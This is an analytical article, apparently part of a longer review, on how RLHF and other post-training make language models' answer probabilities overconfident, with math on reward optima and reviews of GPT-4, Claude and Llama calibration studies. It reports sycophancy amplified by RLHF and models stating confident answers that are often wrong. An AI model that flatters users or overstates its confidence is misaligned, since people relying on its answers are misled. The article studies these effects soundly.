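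This matters to anyone who uses the probabilities, but not to someone who sees only the chosen letter. Suppose a calibrated model and a sharpened model choose the same answers to 100 questions, and 80 are correct. The calibrated model gives every answer a probability of 80%, and the sharpened model gives every answer 95%. A company accepts any answer with a probability of at least 90% and sends the rest to a human reviewer. With the calibrated model, all 100 answers go to the reviewer, who can catch the 20 mistakes, whereas with the sharpened model the company accepts all 100, including the mistakes.

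The two versions of GPT-4 had equal average scores but may not have chosen the same answers, since one could have done better on some exams or questions and worse on others. The scores also do not measure how well the post-trained model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones.

OpenAI also evidently worked to keep RLHF from lowering the exam average. It says on the launch page that RLHF does not improve exam performance and actually degrades it "without active effort", but it doesn't explain what that effort involved. It could have been a change to the training data, an added term in the training objective, or the choice of one version of the model over another, and any of these could also have affected calibration. OpenAI doesn't mention a similar effort to preserve calibration. The plots may therefore show what happened to calibration when developers were protecting only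 exam performance.

OpenAI reports that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, but did much better than GPT-3.5 after RLHF, which followed the same process for both models. In OpenAI's examples, the post-trained model doesn't choose the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks, but it still gets a question about Elvis Presley's father wrong.

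Sharpening leaves the options in the same order, so it can't produce this improvement. Post-training evidently changed many of GPT-4's answers on TruthfulQA, though some of the gain may come from the prompt, since a base model doesn't always treat a question as a request for a truthful answer and may continue the text with a popular one. Post-training also made the model's probabilities on MMLU too extreme. Of these two effects, a temperature adjustment could address only the overconfidence on MMLU.

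It also means that calibration may not have worsened everywhere. If a base model assigns 80% probability to popular misconceptions and is usually wrong, training that shifts this probability to the true answers can reduce calibration error on those questions, even if the model remains overconfident on others. Anthropic's base models were already well calibrated on TruthfulQA when the answer options were labeled with letters, so there may have been little room for improvement. OpenAI plotted calibration only for MMLU.

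### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI disclosed very little about GPT-4, withholding its size, architecture and training details. The calibration figure also leaves questions open, and some of the missing details could affect how large the drop really was.

The plots use a subset of MMLU, which OpenAI describes as 14,000 problems in 57 subjects. The subset could contain a few hundred of these problems or most of them, and it could be a random sample or come from only a handful of subjects. A handful of subjects would be a more serious problem because calibration can differ by subject, as it did for GPT-3. However, both GPT-4 models answered the same questions, so an unusual selection could exaggerate or hide the drop in calibration but is unlikely to have created it.

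OpenAI acknowledges that a minority of the problems in the exams designed for humans had appeared in GPT-4's training data. If some MMLU questions had too, the base model could have been very confident and right about them, which would improve its calibration curve at high confidence. But the post-trained model was built from the same base model, so it would have had the same advantage.

The prompt is a more likely source of distortion. OpenAI doesn't say whether the prompts contained worked examples or whether both models received the same prompt, but it does say that the base model requires prompt engineering "to even know that it should answer the questions". If the researchers gave the base model several examples and the post-trained model only the question, the prompts would account for part of the difference between the plots, because examples improved calibration in Anthropic's tests.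 If they used one prompt for both, it may have suited one model better than the other.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI rescaled the four probabilities to add up to 100%, since the caption refers only to the model's confidence in each choice. Without rescaling, a chat model that usually began its answers with "The answer is" would give all four letters low probabilities, and its curve would tend to lie above the diagonal. The actual curve lies well below the diagonal at high confidence, so either OpenAI rescaled the probabilities or the post-trained model put most of its probability on the letters. The result would be more meaningful in the second case, because it would describe what the model was about to write.

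GPT-4's post-training used feedback from GPT-4 as well as from people, according to OpenAI's launch page. OpenAI spent six months adjusting the model's behaviour and added a second reward signal for safety. A GPT-4 classifier judged whether each response followed the safety rules and had the right style, and its judgement raised or lowered the policy's reward. The prompts for this safety training came from users, from testers who tried to provoke bad behaviour, and from language models. OpenAI wanted the model to refuse harmful requests without refusing acceptable ones.

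None of this was about exam questions, and OpenAI doesn't separate its effect on calibration from that of the main reward. OpenAI also doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the supervised fine-tuning before it. In the GPT-4 system card, a safety document included in the technical report, OpenAI says that it first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations and then trained it with reinforcement learning. Calibration could have started to worsen in the supervised stage, because training a model to imitate a single example answer also teaches it to concentrate its probability. A plot after each stage would have shown whether this happened, but OpenAI published plots only from before the first stage and after the last.

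OpenAI also shows no temperature-adjusted curve. Producing one would have taken almost no work, because fitting a temperature requires only the four probabilities for each question and the right answers, which OpenAI must already have had to draw the plots. Its researchers may have tried this and left it out of a short passage, or they may never have tried it.

Researchers without special access couldn't fill these gaps at the time because they couldn't repeat the comparison. OpenAI offered GPT-4 to developers through the same chat interface as the model behind ChatGPT, and that interface didn't provide token probabilities. OpenAI also didn't make the GPT-4 base model generally available.

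### How the design compares with Anthropic's

The two experiments have different strengths, as the table shows.

| | Anthropic, July 2022 | OpenAI, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | RLHF policies of unstated size, trained from base models of up to 52 billion parameters | GPT-4, size undisclosed |
| Comparison in the figure | Policies before and after a temperature of 2.5 | Base model and post-trained model |
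| Training under test | Context distillation, then reinforcement learning from human feedback | All of post-training, including supervised fine-tuning and a safety reward from GPT-4 |
| Questions | Three unnamed tests | An unspecified subset of MMLU |
| Predictions counted | Presumably every option | Every option |
| Bins | Presumably equal numbers of predictions | Apparently spaced along the confidence scale |
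| Training recipe | Described in detail in an earlier paper | Mostly undisclosed |

OpenAI's plots are better evidence than Anthropic's that post-training reduces calibration. They compare the base and post-trained models on the same questions, and the base model's nearly straight curve shows that GPT-4 was not overconfident from the start. OpenAI's bins also seem to be spread along the confidence scale, so the plots show the middle range. Anthropic put an equal number of predictions in each bin, which would have left few points in that range for a very confident policy.

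Anthropic's results are better evidence than OpenAI's plots about what caused the overconfidence. Anthropic's training had no ordinary supervised fine-tuning stage, so reinforcement learning is the most likely cause. OpenAI's plots can't narrow down the cause in this way. Anthropic also ran three tests to OpenAI's one, and only Anthropic tried to correct the overconfidence.

The results are more convincing together than either is alone, because two companies with different models and different training found overconfidence in the same kind of measurement. A quirk of one company's training is therefore unlikely to explain it. But both used lettered multiple-choice questions and read the probabilities directly, so a problem with that format, such as a chat model's tendency not to begin its answer with a single letter, could have affected both results.

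The results also can't be combined to find out whether Anthropic's repair would have worked on GPT-4. The temperature needed to move each bin in OpenAI's right-hand plot back to the diagonal depends on how each question's remaining probability was divided among the other options, which the plot doesn't show. At a temperature of 2.5, one option at 80% would fall to 64% and another to 47%, depending on how the other 20% was divided, but both are in the same bin.

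## Why training for reward would make answer probabilities too extreme

Pre-training scores a model on the probabilities it gives to the possible continuations of a text, while reinforcement learning scores it only on the response it produces. This difference alone would lead us to expect overconfident answer probabilities, even if the reward were always correct.

### Log loss and reward have different optima

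Pre-training minimises log loss (also called cross-entropy), the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model meets many questions that it can't tell apart, and the right answer is A for 80% of them and B for the rest. If the model gives A a probability of $q$ every time, its average log loss is

$$L(q) = -0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q).$$

The average log loss is lowest at $q = 0.8$. Raising $q$ further lowers the loss a little on the questions where A is right but raises it more on the others, where it grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score.

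Now let the model write one letter, drawn at random according to its probabilities, and give it a point if the letter is right. Its average reward is

$$R(q) = 0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q.$$

This line rises all the way to $q = 1$, so the best policy answers A every time.

| Probability given to A | Average log loss | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.592 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 0.640 | 0.77 |
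| 99% | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.80 |

The calibrated model gets only 68% of its sampled answers right because it answers B a fifth of the time. Always answering A gets 80%. Reward training therefore improves sampled accuracy but makes the model less calibrated. Someone who always takes the model's top choice gets 80% either way, so the sharpening doesn't help them.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that whenever one text scores highest, the policy with the best expected reward puts all its probability on that text. They stress that this would happen even with a flawless reward function, and even if training tried every possible response. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the problem to the objective, and proposes dividing each response's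 reward by the probability the policy gave it. A response then gains nothing from already being common, and the policy's probabilities end up proportional to the rewards. In the example, A earns 0.8 on average and B earns 0.2, so this training would leave the policy giving A 80% probability and B 20%.

Harsher marking would not stop the probabilities from becoming too extreme. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose exam rules that give zero points for "I don't know" and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering scores better on average only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.9$ the deduction is 9 points, and answering A, which has an 80% chance of being right, scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average. The best policy is then to say "I don't know" every time, which is better behaviour but still puts all the probability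 on one response.

### Why a base model ends up roughly calibrated

No real model reaches the lowest possible log loss, so the example above doesn't show whether pre-training produces calibration in practice. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimizing log loss can leave simple models badly calibrated. For example, two equally common classes of points might be spread evenly, one from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. Where they overlap, the chance of either class is one half, and elsewhere it is 0 or 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss is miscalibrated. A constant prediction of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss is higher.

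They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its probabilities would lower the loss. If answers given 90% are right 80% of the time, changing every "90%" to "80%" cuts the average log loss on them from 0.545 to 0.500. The result also holds approximately. For squared error, if the best smooth relabelling would lower the loss by 0.0001, the calibration error (on a measure better behaved than ECE) is at most 0.01.

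A deep network can learn a simple relabelling itself, so a long training run should already have made such gains. Błasiok and colleagues offer this last step as a plausible intuition, not a theorem. It helps explain why the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested were so overconfident despite also being trained on log loss. Those networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss did not reflect their overconfidence on new images. A large language model trains on most of its text about once, so its training loss stays close to its loss on new text.

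Kalai and colleagues make the argument concrete for language models. Take all the responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability, multiply those probabilities by a common factor $s$, and renormalise. The slope of the log loss at $s = 1$ has the size

$$\delta = \bigl|\,\hat{p}(\mathcal{A}) - p(\mathcal{A})\,\bigr|,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses above the threshold, $\hat{p}(\mathcal{A})$ the total probability the model gives them, and $p(\mathcal{A})$ how often they occur in the training text. For a four-option question with one right answer, the threshold is one third. Suppose the options above it receive 90% of the probability on average but include the right answer only 80% of the time. Then $\delta$ is 0.1, and shrinking those probabilities slightly would lower the loss. If the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment, training would already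 have made it.

This guarantee is weak because it concerns only one threshold, whereas ECE covers the whole scale, and because errors can cancel. A model could set the probabilities of its law answers ten points too high and those of its chemistry answers ten points too low, and $\delta$ would be zero if the two subjects were equally common. A model that gives every possible response the same probability also has a $\delta$ of zero. The average is taken over all the training text, and exam questions with lettered options are a very small part of it.

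It is also an average over text, not facts. If web pages repeat a misconception 80% of the time, a model minimises log loss by giving the misconception 80% probability. Exam questions probably avoid most of this problem, since the letter that follows "Answer:" in a document usually comes from an answer key. The theory therefore makes the nearly straight curves of the base models unsurprising, but doesn't guarantee them. In 2025, Preetum Nakkiran, who co-wrote the relabelling result, tested related predictions on open models with other colleagues.

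### What the KL penalty changes

RLHF normally adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, so its optimum is less extreme than "always A". Write $p(y)$ for the reference model's probability of a response $y$, $r(y)$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty (Bai and colleagues' $\lambda$). The policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}.$$

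To find the maximum, define a candidate policy

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Put this into $J$, and the terms in $p$ cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself.

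The formula is much older than language models, and physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution (*Exponential families from a single KL identity*, 2026). For RLHF, Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence. A policy trained this way keeps some of the original model's spread of probability across answers.

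For calibration, the useful version compares two options:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \ln\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} + \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\beta}.$$

Reward training adds an amount to the log-odds, while temperature scaling divides them all by the same number. A single temperature can therefore exactly undo the training only if the amount added was proportional to the original log-odds.

### When one temperature can undo the training

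It is proportional if the reward equals $\ln p(y)$. The optimum is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{\ln p(y)/\beta} = p(y)^{\,1 + 1/\beta},$$

and a temperature of $T = 1 + 1/\beta$ restores $p$ exactly. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove this for training that deliberately uses the model's own log-probability as the reward. At $\beta = 1$, an 80/20 split becomes 94/6, and a temperature of 2 brings it back. Anthropic's 2.5 would correspond to a $\beta$ of two thirds, which turns 80/20 into 97/3.

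Nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI reported rewarding a model for its own log-probability, but human preferences could produce a similar reward. If 80% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a well-calibrated preference model scores A higher by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 points. If the base model also gives A 80% and B 20%, that lead equals the difference between their log-probabilities. The reward then duplicates information already in the base model's probabilities, and the optimal policy includes it twice.

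A preference for familiar text could also make probabilities too extreme. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-training reduces variety largely because the annotators who produce preference data systematically favour familiar text, which is roughly the text to which a base model gives high probability. If this bias adds $a \ln p(y)$ to the reward, a temperature of $1 + a/\beta$ removes its effect. The bias may matter less when the answer is only a letter on a multiple-choice exam, since no letter is much more familiar than another.

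Even in the exact case, the temperature has to be applied to whole responses. Suppose a model starts its reply with either of two words, each half the time. The first word always leads to the same sentence, and the second leads to any of four equally likely sentences. Squaring the probabilities of the five sentences and renormalising raises the first word's probability to 80%, because the second word's half was divided among four sentences before squaring. Applying a temperature of 2 to the opening word alone lowers this only to 67%, not to the original 50%. Tomihari and Sato give the general formula, in which sharpening whole responses favours opening words with more predictable continuations. A one-letter answer avoids this problem unless training has taught the policy to add an explanation after the letter.

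If the policy gets one point for a correct answer, the average reward for an answer equals its chance of being correct. For a calibrated base model, that chance is $p$, the probability the model gives the answer. With two options, training adds $(2p - 1)/\beta$ to the log-odds. The table uses $\beta = 0.2$.

| Before training | After training | Temperature that restores the original | First option at T = 3 |
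|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 80/20 | 3.5 | 61.5% |
| 80/20 | 98.8/1.2 | 3.2 | 81% |
| 95/5 | 99.94/0.06 | 2.5 | 92% |

The original log-odds in the three rows are 0.41, 1.39 and 2.94, and training adds 1, 3 and 4.5. The addition grows proportionally more slowly than the log-odds because no answer can be right more than 100% of the time, so the confident answers need a lower temperature than the doubtful ones. But a single temperature of 3 brings all three within three percentage points of their original probabilities. On a chart with ten points, the overconfidence would look fixed. We therefore can't use Anthropic's finding that one temperature "largely" fixed its policies to tell which of these rewards is closer to the truth.

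The formula predicts the size of the effect badly. At Bai and colleagues' penalty weight of 0.001, a lead of 0.01 points on the preference model's scale, enough to win 50.25% of comparisons, would multiply a response's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A policy at that optimum would put nearly all its probability on one response, and a temperature of 2.5 would make little difference. If Kadavath and colleagues used the same weight, their policies must have been far from the optimum on exam questions.

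One likely explanation is that training stopped long before the optimum, which in practice may restrain a policy more than the penalty does. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence, and that the usual learning algorithm already limits the size of each step. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) adds that many practical algorithms optimise only an approximation of the objective. Another likely explanation is that Anthropic rewarded conversation, not the letters of multiple-choice answers. The derivation covers responses that the training rewards, so applying it to a bare "B" assumes that sharpening learned in conversation carries over. That is plausible, since the same network produces both, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

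### Rewards that change the order of the answers

So far the reward has favoured the answer that was already most likely, but it can also depend on tone, length or raters' mistakes. Suppose the base model gives A 60% and B 40%, which is calibrated, and raters like the way B sounds enough to score it 0.3 points higher. At $\beta = 0.2$, this subtracts 1.5 from A's log-odds of 0.41, so the policy gives A 25% and B 75%. Temperature scaling can't make A the more likely answer again. At best, it can flatten the two probabilities towards 50/50.

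Small biases can have large effects at a low $\beta$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the change in any trait of the responses, such as agreement with the user, between the base model and the optimum equals the covariance between the trait and $e^{r/\beta}$ among the base model's responses, divided by $Z$. For example, a base model might give two replies with equal probability, one of which agrees with a user's mistake. If raters prefer that reply 52.5% of the time, its reward is 0.1 points higher, and the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.02$ gives it 99.3% of the time.

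RLHF can produce a distorted policy even when preferences are recorded perfectly, because the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor that depends on the reward. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case of this distortion "preference collapse". If raters prefer A to B by 60 to 40, but the reference model gives A only 1%, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ gives A about 1.5%, so the majority's preference has almost no effect.

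When a bias favours the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others, it also makes the model's probabilities worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and mapping each probability to a new value cannot fix that. There was room for such errors, because the crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' project agreed with the researchers only 63% of the time, according to Korbak and colleagues.

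The exam results suggest that these errors did not worsen the ranking of many answers. GPT-4's average on the multiple-choice exams barely changed after RLHF. Widespread reordering by style would probably have lowered it, although OpenAI's efforts to protect exam scores may have hidden some of the damage. The success of Anthropic's single temperature also suggests that there was little harmful reordering.

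### Saying an answer and assigning it a probability

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, argued in March 2023 that the GPT-4 plots were roughly what one should expect. He was replying to a reader who had taken them to show the confidence the model states in its answers. If a model puts the chance of A at 80% and of B at 20%, he would want it to say A every time, or better still "probably A", rather than say B a fifth of the time. A base model's probabilities describe what text is likely to come next, whereas a policy's probabilities describe what it will say, and training has adjusted them to earn high ratings. For most agents, the probability of saying "yes" is not the probability they assign to "yes" being true.

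On this view, the right-hand plot compares accuracy with the wrong quantity. The plot doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4 lost knowledge in post-training, because the 80% estimate might still be present elsewhere in the network, or the model might state it if someone asked how sure it was. Anthropic's successful repair fits this view well.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar split. When prompts called for a uniform choice among options, the tuned models gave the same option on more than 94% of calls, although they could describe the right distribution in words. In some cases the log-odds between options exceeded 14, or more than a million to one. At log-odds of 14, a temperature of 2.5 would still leave the favourite 270 times as likely as its rival. The prompts tested random choice, not factual knowledge, so the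 result shows only that a model can describe a distribution correctly and still sample from a very different one.

The same disagreement had arisen over Korbak and colleagues' claim that nobody would want a language model to produce only one text, even if that text is truly the best. In the discussion under *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, a blog version of their paper, one commenter objected that the best action is not random, and that developers who want variety should reward variety. A reply attributed the difference to whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. Variety has no value for an exam question with one right answer, but a full distribution is still useful because it lets people measure the model's uncertainty, as the paper notes in a footnote citing Kadavath and colleagues. Christiano's argument therefore does little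 to help a company that uses answer probabilities to decide which answers a person should check, since the model may still have the knowledge but the company can no longer read it from those probabilities.

One reply to Christiano was that good feedback should keep the two probabilities matched. If a question allows only "yes" or "no", an ideal reward would depend only on whether the answer is true, so an agent would have no reason to say anything it didn't believe. The calculation earlier in this section counts against this, because the reward there depended only on the truth and the optimum was still 100% for A. Truthful feedback makes the policy choose the likelier answer, but it can make the policy's probabilities match the likelihood only if the score depends on those probabilities.

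Developers can design such a score for stated confidence. Under the Brier score, a policy that is right 80% of the time has an average penalty of 0.16 if it states 80% and 0.20 if it states 100%. *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models* (2024) describes similar training of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, which applied a proper scoring rule to the predictions that readers make from the model's text. The training improved calibration over strong baselines tuned for factual accuracy without reducing accuracy, and the improvement carried over to question sets and biographies outside the training data. But rewarding calibrated statements doesn't push the token probabilities towards calibration, since the ideal policy in the Brier example writes "A, 80% sure" with a probability of 100%. Christiano doubted that ordinary RLHF rewards stated confidence properly, because a learned reward function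 is unlikely to make fine quantitative distinctions.

Another reader accepted his argument but pointed out that it doesn't explain why the bins from 10% to 40% stayed so much closer to the diagonal than those from 60% to 90%. The objection has some force, because always giving the best answer would put every prediction at 0% or 100%. GPT-4's post-training evidently stopped short of that, and partial sharpening does produce the uneven pattern. For example, if the base model gives 40% to one option and 20% to each of three others, a policy trained with a reward for being right and $\beta = 0.2$ gives them about 64% and 12%. The favourite is now 24 points too high, but each of the others is only 8 points too low, because three options share the loss. The pattern is therefore consistent with Christiano's explanation if training was incomplete, but it doesn't favour that explanation over other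 causes of sharpening.

### Imitation and calibrated statements

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, has made almost the opposite of the log-loss argument. He argues that training a model to imitate people gives it no incentive to be calibrated, while reinforcement learning does, because a consistently overconfident agent earns less reward.

He argues that the effect of imitation depends on what the imitated person knows. Suppose experts answer the 80/20 questions from the first example. They know each answer, so they write "It's A" or "It's B" and never "I'm not sure". A model that can't tell the questions apart learns to write "It's A" 80% of the time and "It's B" 20% of the time, without ever expressing doubt. It is in effect guessing a fact that the experts knew, and about 32% of its statements are false. A model that imitates someone who knows less than it does may instead ask for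 information it doesn't need.

This conflicts with the log-loss argument much less than it seems to. In the example, the model gives "It's A" a probability of 80%, and A is right 80% of the time, so its answer probabilities are perfectly calibrated even though its sentences are overconfident. Gao's argument is about the confidence expressed in the text, whereas the two laboratories plotted the model's answer probabilities.

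The same distinction applies to Gao's point about reinforcement learning. A policy that can ask for help or write "I don't know" gets more reward by doing so at the right moments, as under Kalai and colleagues' exam rules. It can learn this even as its probability of producing the best response approaches 1. How well it learns depends on the reward, and Gao warns that a flawed reward causes its own problems. He also notes that the usual KL penalty applies equally to changes that improve calibration and to other changes, so adjusting its weight probably isn't enough to get the benefits without the harm.

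The log-loss argument is weaker for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually uses the same loss as pre-training, but on far fewer examples, and developers often train on them more than once. A network can then fit those examples more closely than it predicts new ones, as the older image classifiers did, and become overconfident before any training for reward.

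## Tests of deployed models by outside researchers

The theory predicts that post-training makes a model's answer probabilities too extreme. In 2023, outside researchers could check only part of this, because companies sold finished models and rarely gave access to the base models behind them. A test of a finished model measures its calibration, but not how post-training changed it. If the finished model's calibration error is 0.10, the base model's error might have been 0.02 or 0.20, so post-training could have made calibration worse or better.

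Such tests can still show whether the overconfidence extends beyond MMLU and multiple-choice questions, and whether the confidence users see is also too high.

### GPT-4 on medical exam questions

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* appeared in the same month as OpenAI's plots. Four of its researchers were at Microsoft and one was at OpenAI, so the team was not entirely outside OpenAI. They tested GPT-4 on 2,549 official practice questions and found that its confidence of 96% was three points higher than its accuracy of 93%.

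The GPT-4 curve almost certainly comes from the released model, after post-training, because the researchers label it "GPT-4" and call the base model "GPT-4-base". They report that the base model scored 3 to 5 points higher than the released model on their medical tests, but they give no calibration curve for it. They could probably have repeated OpenAI's before-and-after comparison on new questions by including one.

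Lost accuracy could explain much of the overconfidence on the medical questions, but not on OpenAI's own exams. If a calibrated model loses four points of accuracy and its probabilities stay the same, it becomes four points overconfident without any sharpening. That is more than the three-point gap at 0.96.

The gap is also much smaller than Anthropic's result would suggest. If the base model was well calibrated on these questions and post-training sharpened its probabilities by the amount a temperature of 2.5 would undo, answers at 96% would be right only about 60% to 80% of the time, depending on how the remaining 4% was split among the other options. A temperature of about 1.2 is enough to bring 96% down to 93%.

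However, such a mild correction doesn't fit OpenAI's plot well. It would lower an 80% answer only to between 72% and 76%, but the bins in that part of the plot are well below the diagonal. No single amount of sharpening explains both results. They may differ because the questions, and perhaps the prompts, were different.

The team also tested GPT-3.5, which did far worse. When it was about 96% confident, it was right 55% of the time, hardly better than its overall accuracy of about 50%. GPT-4's accuracy at that confidence level was well above its overall 84% to 87%, so its confidence helped to identify the right answers. The team suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the comparison can't establish this because the two models differed in both pre-training and post-training.

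To make the model answer with a letter, the researchers added 25 to the logit of each answer letter. This multiplies the letter's odds against any token that isn't an answer letter by about 72 billion but leaves the ratios between the letters unchanged. By itself, this would hide how rarely the model might have started with a letter, as rescaling the four probabilities does. But their chat prompt also began the model's reply with the word "Answer" and an opening bracket, so a letter was the natural next token.

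*SupportCal* (2026) partly fills in the missing comparison for other models. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it found that base models were generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions. This is why some methods for repairing calibration use a base model as a guide.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Tian and colleagues used 1,000 general trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA. They estimated answer probabilities from the share of ten samples that agreed. The prompts listed no answer options, so the model wrote a short answer, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether two answers meant the same thing.

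Tian and colleagues did not use the lettered format that Anthropic and OpenAI had used, so quirks of that format could not have affected their results. They still found ChatGPT's probabilities consistently overconfident on the science questions.

The researchers compared these estimates with several kinds of stated confidence. The table gives the ECE before and after temperature scaling. "Stated" means the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and they took the guess with the highest probability.

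| Model | Confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sampled | 0.140 → 0.097 | 0.256 → 0.180 | 0.451 → 0.317 |
| | Stated | 0.054 → 0.057 | 0.065 → 0.051 | 0.203 → 0.189 |
| GPT-4 | Sampled | 0.078 → 0.067 | 0.219 → 0.165 | 0.445 → 0.334 |
| | Stated | 0.041 → 0.039 | 0.056 → 0.059 | 0.198 → 0.144 |
| Claude 1 | Sampled | 0.074 → 0.079 | 0.216 → 0.149 | 0.432 → 0.304 |
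| | Stated | 0.075 → 0.079 | 0.151 → 0.057 | 0.372 → 0.105 |
| Claude 2 | Sampled | 0.089 → 0.089 | 0.181 → 0.176 | 0.409 → 0.368 |
| | Stated | 0.072 → 0.063 | 0.048 → 0.052 | 0.274 → 0.075 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Sampled | 0.151 → 0.124 | 0.266 → 0.189 | 0.405 → 0.361 |
| | Stated | 0.069 → 0.079 | 0.105 → 0.043 | 0.231 → 0.102 |

Before scaling, stated confidence has the lower error in 14 of the 15 comparisons, often by half or more. One passage of the paper describes the gaps in its ECE as squared, so these figures are best compared with one another. The result fits Christiano's argument that a policy may keep a reasonable estimate of its chances of being right even when its answer probabilities no longer reflect it.

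Temperature scaling never removed more than a third of the error in the sampled probabilities. This may be due to the sampling method rather than a flaw in Anthropic's repair. A model that gives the same answer 97% of the time will repeat it in all ten samples about 74% of the time. The estimated probability is then 100%, which temperature scaling cannot change. Taking twenty samples did not meaningfully improve ChatGPT's calibration, but all twenty samples from such a model would still match more than half the time. Scaling might have worked much better with real token probabilities.

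Claude's samples were also distorted because Tian and colleagues used its default setting, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. Any token that has at least 70% on its own is therefore always chosen, so the samples agree more often than samples from the model's full distribution would.

The advantage of stated confidence depended heavily on the prompt. For ChatGPT on the science questions, the error was 0.065 when the model listed four guesses, 0.234 when it gave a single guess and a probability together, and 0.340 when it answered first and stated its confidence in a second message. The last figure is worse than the 0.256 for the sampled probabilities, so a company that asks "How sure are you?" after each answer may get the least reliable of these estimates. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer did not help.

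Better calibration also did not always mean better discrimination. Tian and colleagues measured how accurate the remaining answers were as they discarded the least confident ones, averaged over all cut-offs. For GPT-4 on trivia, the score was about the same for stated and sampled confidence. For Claude 1 it fell from 0.915 with sampled probabilities to 0.814 with four stated guesses, and Llama 2 also did worse. Their stated numbers were closer to the right level on average but less useful for deciding which answers to check. (Some of the difference may come from accuracy, since asking for four guesses can change the answer.)

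Tian and colleagues tested only short, factual questions and left open whether the results would hold for reasoning or longer answers. Every model was hardest to calibrate on TruthfulQA. Part of the error there may come from grading, because the researchers found it difficult to judge correctness when a dataset lists only one right answer.

Of the models tested, only Llama 2 had an available base version, which Meta had released at 70 billion parameters. The base version's token probabilities were generally better calibrated than those of the chat version, and Tian and colleagues present this as a replication of OpenAI's finding.

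More recent results for stated confidence are less encouraging. *BAS* (2026) tested models including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B on SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, and found calibration errors typically between 60% and 90%. An overconfident model can have an error of 60% only if at least 60% of its answers are wrong, so these models must have stated high confidence on questions they mostly could not answer. Good stated calibration on easier trivia evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration on hard questions.

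The same work corrected the stated confidences with isotonic regression, which uses a set of marked answers to map each confidence level to the accuracy observed at that level. The only constraint is that higher confidence can't map to lower accuracy. The error fell to low single digits, and a fairly small set of marked answers was enough for most of the reduction. But a low error doesn't by itself show that the corrected confidences separate good answers from bad ones.

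### Confident wording

Most users see a model's confidence in sentences such as "I'm certain it's B" or "It could be B", not as a probability or percentage. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of wording in nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They tested each model on 284 MMLU questions with 49 different prompts, most of which included a request to express certainty or uncertainty in words.

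Among replies to prompts that asked for more than a bare answer, about 20% contained confident wording and 14% contained hedges. Replies with confident wording were right more often than those with hedges (53% versus 32%), but nearly half of the confident replies were wrong.

Zhou and colleagues then tried Anthropic's remedy and raised the models' sampling temperature to its maximum. They report, without figures, that the models still favored confident wording. This is to be expected, because raising the temperature narrows the lead of the more likely phrase but never reverses it. If a model writes "I'm sure" 80% of the time and "maybe" 20% of the time, a temperature of 2 changes the split to 67/33.

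Even an equal split between hedged and confident answers would not help much, because a higher temperature makes hedges more common in right and wrong answers alike, and users need them mainly in the wrong ones. Rescaling the probabilities was enough to correct Anthropic's policies, but with wording, the model has learned to prefer one style of sentence over another. Zhou and colleagues conclude that calibrating a model's probabilities and calibrating its language are separate problems.

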